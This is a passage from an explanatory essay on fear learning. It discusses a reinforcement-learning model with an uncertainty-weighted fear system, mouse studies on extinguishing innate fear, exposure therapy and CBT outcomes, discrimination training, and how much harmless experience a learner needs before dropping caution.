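| With fear that depends on uncertainty | 7,864 |

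Most of the improvement came from the general preference, which for most people favored touching the jellyfish. Constant fear improved the score by only 12 points, and flexible fear by 96. The models ranked in the same order when they also had to predict reaction times.

Uncertainty always decreased during the experiment, which weakens the evidence. Fear's influence could have faded because of something else that changed with practice, such as growing used to the shocks. Mahajan and colleagues recognize that a stricter test would make some colours less predictable in the second half. If the influence of fear then rose again for those colours, practice alone couldn't explain it.

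A much more critical reviewer of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* argued that an ordinary learner might do as well as the two-system agent if the researchers increased its punishments. Mahajan and colleagues accept that this is possible and don't claim that a separate fear system is necessary. They argue that such a system is a plausible way for a brain to produce the same sensitivity to punishment, and that it keeps a memory of pain that rewards can't erase.

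The reviewer also called the jellyfish task artificial, since few people would keep touching something that had stung them dozens of times. Another reviewer thought the human experiment was limited but sufficient to show that the model could describe people's behaviour. That reviewer also noticed that an agent would have had to meet a great deal of danger to learn which actions counted as withdrawal. The researchers had determined this by training the agent beforehand in the same world, with punishments and no rewards. Mahajan and colleagues treat this training as a stand-in for evolution, so their pain totals exclude the pain of acquiring the aversion.

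*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) built on this work by simulating four vehicles that had to locate a radio transmitter in a building, part of which had no satellite positioning. A built-in bias discouraged the vehicles from entering that part and encouraged them to go through doorways. Vehicles with the bias learned faster and kept well away from the area without positioning, while vehicles with the same planning ability but no bias travelled along its edge. The full system became stable after about 200 episodes.

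However, the weight of this bias was constant, while the balance between habit and planning changed with experience. The vehicles could also reach the transmitter without crossing the area they avoided, so the bias never conflicted with the task. The study supports warning agents about particular places, but it doesn't test whether fear should fade.

The flexible weight relies on surprise, which is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. A robot on a slippery but harmless floor would keep making prediction errors, so its fear would stay strong even after it had learned all it could. In the simulated worlds, an unexpectedly good result also raises u, because the rule ignores the direction of the error. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate different kinds of uncertainty. A better measure would fall when the agent had nothing more to learn, even if outcomes still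 varied.

### Can harmless experience remove an innate fear?

Mice often respond less to a looming disc after one or two harmless exposures. In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025) found that longer training can remove the response almost entirely. They showed mice the disc repeatedly on six consecutive days, with no shelter to run to. When these mice later saw the disc with a shelter available, they did not freeze or hide significantly more than before it appeared. Mice that had spent the same time in the box without seeing the disc still froze and hid more when it appeared.

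The effect was still present three weeks later, and it carried over to a room with a different smell, floor and walls. After extinction, learned fears often return when time passes or the setting changes.

The researchers then paired the disc with a foot shock. After one pairing, the mice froze again when they saw the disc the next day. A shock without the disc didn't have this effect, which suggests the shock hadn't merely made the mice jumpy. The same training also didn't make mice afraid of a disc that only grew darker, which had never frightened them. Some trace of the original fear had apparently survived the harmless exposures and made the looming disc easier to fear again.

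Only part of the response returned. The mice froze but did not run for shelter significantly more often, which may leave them less well protected against a bird that is already diving. The midbrain regions that normally drive the response had become less active when the mice saw the disc, and largely remained so after the shock. Freezing now depended on certain cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Silencing those cells had no effect on the original fear but prevented the relearned fear. When the researchers stopped silencing them 90 seconds later, the mice froze.

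Qi, Treloar and colleagues found that a fear reduced in one place can remain strong in another (*Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*, 2026). Mice usually freeze when a small disc moves slowly across an overhead screen, like a bird of prey cruising rather than attacking. The researchers showed mice the disc 130 times in about nine minutes, starting with a disc barely visible against the background and gradually increasing the contrast. Afterward, these mice froze on 30 percent of trials, compared with 93 percent for mice without this training.

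The reduction lasted at least a week and held when the disc crossed the screen in a different direction, but it did not carry over to a box with different walls and floor. The table shows how often two groups of nine mice froze as the researchers moved them between the training box and the other box.

| First test | Freezing on day 0 | Freezing in the other box on day 1 | Freezing back in the first box on days 5 to 9 |
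|---|---|---|---|
| In the training box | 33% | 80% | 30% |
| In a different box | 87% | 26% | 85% |

The mice froze less whenever they returned to the training box, so they had not lost what they learned there. They seem to have learned that the disc was harmless in that box. Staying cautious elsewhere is useful, because a shadow may be harmless in a barn but belong to a hawk in the field next to it.

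It is unclear why the results of Conway and colleagues carried over to a new place and those of Qi and colleagues did not. Conway and colleagues trained mice for six days with a looming disc, while Qi and colleagues trained them for nine minutes with a disc that passed overhead. Either the length of training or the type of disc could explain the difference. If mice trained for six days with the passing disc stayed calm in a new box, the length of training would be the more likely cause.

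### Exposure therapy

Exposure therapy treats people in a similar way. A person with a spider phobia might look at pictures of spiders, then stand near one in a jar, and finally let one walk over their hand. The therapist encourages them to stay in each situation without protecting themselves, so they get the kind of evidence that Solomon's dogs missed by jumping and the fox missed by walking past burrows.

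Exposure, like other forms of extinction, leaves the old fear intact and adds new learning that competes with it. This preserves some protection, since the fear can return quickly if the danger does. But the fear can also return when there is no danger, especially in a place where the person has not practised exposure.

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) often includes exposure, and it also helps people change how they think about a threat. *CBT Most Effective for PTSD, Specific Phobias* (Psychiatric News, 2025) describes an analysis by Pim Cuijpers and colleagues of 375 trials, with 32,968 adults who had various mental disorders. CBT had its largest effects on specific phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder. The analysis, *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (2025), reports differences of more than 0.94 standard deviations between treated patients and those on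 a waiting list. The differences ranged from 0.22 to 1.13 in trials that compared CBT with usual care.

Waiting-list trials, the usual kind for anxiety disorders, probably make the therapy look better than a comparison with another treatment would, and they don't show how much of the benefit comes from exposure. *A scoping review investigating the use of exposure for the treatment* and prevention of anxiety in young people is a better test of exposure itself, because it covers 11 trials with people aged 14 to 24 that compared exposure with active treatments that did not specifically include it. Exposure did better by 0.65 standard deviations after treatment and 0.66 at follow-up. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person in the exposure group did better than about 74 percent of the comparison group. However, many of the trials combined exposure with other techniques, and none focused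 on young people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder.

Few trials measure avoidance directly. *Innovative virtual reality exposure therapy for anxiety and posttraumatic stress disorder* found only three that did so for virtual reality exposure. On average, avoidance fell by 1.31 standard deviations more than in the comparison groups, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 2.61 and the results varied widely between trials. Virtual reality could still be useful for practising situations that are hard to arrange safely, such as standing on a high ledge.

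Many people's fear returns after treatment. *Durability of treatment effects following internet‐delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for depression and anxiety* cites a meta-analysis that found relapse rates between 13 and 42 percent in the two years after CBT for anxiety. The rates are higher over longer periods, although the studies include people who recovered without CBT. *Recurrence of anxiety disorders and its predictors in the general population* describes a 12-year study of patients from treatment centres, in which the disorder returned in 39 percent of those who had recovered from social phobia and 58 percent of those who had recovered from panic disorder and agoraphobia.

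Continued practice may help prevent relapse. In one trial in *Psychological interventions to prevent relapse in anxiety and depression*, 5.2 percent of patients who received maintenance sessions of CBT had relapsed after 21 months, compared with 18.4 percent of those who received only assessments. In another trial, about two thirds of patients coming off antidepressants relapsed, whether or not they also received CBT. Extra therapy may therefore be less effective at preventing relapse when patients are also stopping medication, but this comparison is uncertain because the two trials studied different patients.

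Exposure requires people to approach what they fear, and many never start. In *The efficacy of augmented reality exposure therapy*, a spider phobia trial, 67 percent of the 176 eligible people did not accept the invitation, for various reasons. Those who begin usually continue. In Cuijpers and colleagues' analysis, 8 percent of people receiving CBT for a specific phobia dropped out, compared with 24 percent for post-traumatic stress disorder.

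People may also avoid less if they are rewarded for doing something else. In *Transitions from avoidance*, people learned to avoid a cue and then tended to avoid similar ones. Some of them later earned rewards for other behaviour in a new setting, and they avoided the similar cues less there than in the original setting. People without this training showed no such difference, so a change of setting was not enough by itself. The training left more of the avoidance intact where the original danger had been, which helps if that danger may still exist.

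### Learning to tell danger from safety

Exposure weakens the response to a feared thing, while discrimination training tries to keep the response to real danger and remove it from harmless things that look similar. Therapists use a version of this training to treat post-traumatic stress disorder. One man had survived a head-on collision at night, and bright lights against a dark background brought back memories of it. In therapy he looked at various lights in the dark and concentrated on how each differed from the headlights he had seen before the crash.

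*Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* describes a laboratory test of the idea with 80 healthy volunteers. Half saw 30 pairs of shapes and judged whether each pair differed in shape, in colour or not at all. The other half saw the same shapes one at a time and matched them with words as quickly as possible.

Both groups then learned that triangles at one end of a white-to-black range led to a shock and those at the other end did not. In the final test, they saw the safe triangles and six shades of grey in between, and could press a key to prevent a possible shock. None of these triangles ever led to a shock. People who had practised comparing shapes pressed the key less often for the greys that resembled the safe triangles.

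Yet the two groups expected shocks equally often, so the practice seems to have changed people's behaviour without changing their beliefs. That is odd if it worked by helping them recognize the safe triangles. The difference in avoidance was only just significant. The researchers also didn't measure avoidance before the training, so the groups might have differed from the start. They analysed only the 66 people who had clearly learned which triangles led to shocks, so the results may not apply to people who find such differences hard to learn.

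Pressing the key also seems to have had no downside for the volunteers. When avoidance has no downside, even a tiny chance of a shock is a good reason to press, so the people who pressed more often were not necessarily too cautious. An experiment in which volunteers lost some money with each press would better test whether the training reduces harmful avoidance.

Other studies support the idea that fear narrows when people can tell things apart. *Reducing Generalization of Conditioned Fear* describes an experiment in which researchers measured how different two faces had to be before a person could reliably distinguish them. After one face was paired with something unpleasant, people expected the same from faces they could not reliably distinguish from it, but not from faces they could. *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization* reports that fear spread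 less in people who had learned about both a safe cue and a dangerous one than in people who had learned only about the dangerous one.

An artificial agent can benefit in the same way, as the island agent did when it received its distance from the water. Designers who know what information distinguishes danger from safety can give it to the agent directly, without making the agent take more risks.

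Discrimination training can't help when nothing the animal can perceive separates the harmless cue from the dangerous one. If a venomous snake and a harmless one look identical to an animal, it has to avoid both or accept some bites. The training can also teach the wrong difference. A person who learns that small dogs are safe because all the small dogs in therapy were friendly may be bitten by one that isn't. Some people can already tell a harmless cue from a dangerous one but are startled by both, so they may need something other than practice at comparing them.

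### How much harmless experience is enough?

Exposure and flexible fear both rely on harmless experience, but a run of harmless experiences can mean that a rare danger has not yet appeared. Suppose an impala should run from a certain noise if more than 1 in 1,000 such noises come from a lion. If exactly 1 in 1,000 do, the impala still has a 37 percent chance of hearing the noise 1,000 times without meeting a lion.

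To reduce the chance of being misled to 5 percent, it would have to hear about 3,000 harmless noises. More generally, an animal that relies only on its own experience needs roughly

n = 3H/C

harmless encounters before it stops avoiding something, where H is the harm from the danger and C is what the animal loses by avoiding it. If the harm is ten times the loss, about 30 encounters are enough. The number rises in proportion to the harm, so the most severe dangers need the most practice and allow the fewest mistakes.

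The flexible weight in Mahajan and colleagues' model doesn't follow this rule. It falls as outcomes become more predictable, at a rate that doesn't depend on how bad the possible harm is. If the learning rate η is 0.05 and the agent meets no more surprises, the weight drops to a tenth of its starting value after 45 steps. There would still be a 64 percent chance that a danger that strikes on 1 percent of steps hadn't appeared by then. The fear system's prediction of pain would also shrink with every painless visit.

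If the agent survives when the danger finally comes, the surprise raises the weight again, much as one shock restored freezing in the mice. This doesn't help if the first encounter is fatal. The critical reviewer also pointed out that a large enough promised reward could still lead the agent to its death. The model limits total pain but doesn't rule out a single disaster.

People in exposure therapy can rely on more than their own experience. A therapist can choose a spider that is known to be harmless, and safety records from millions of flights show that flying is much less dangerous than a frightened passenger believes. Because the records already show the risk, the patient's few flights only need to change the fear. Engineers can do something similar by testing a robot in a simulator or with a supervisor ready to stop it, provided the tests include the rare dangers. Otherwise, the robot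 can lose its caution because it has never encountered those dangers, like an impala that has never met a lion.
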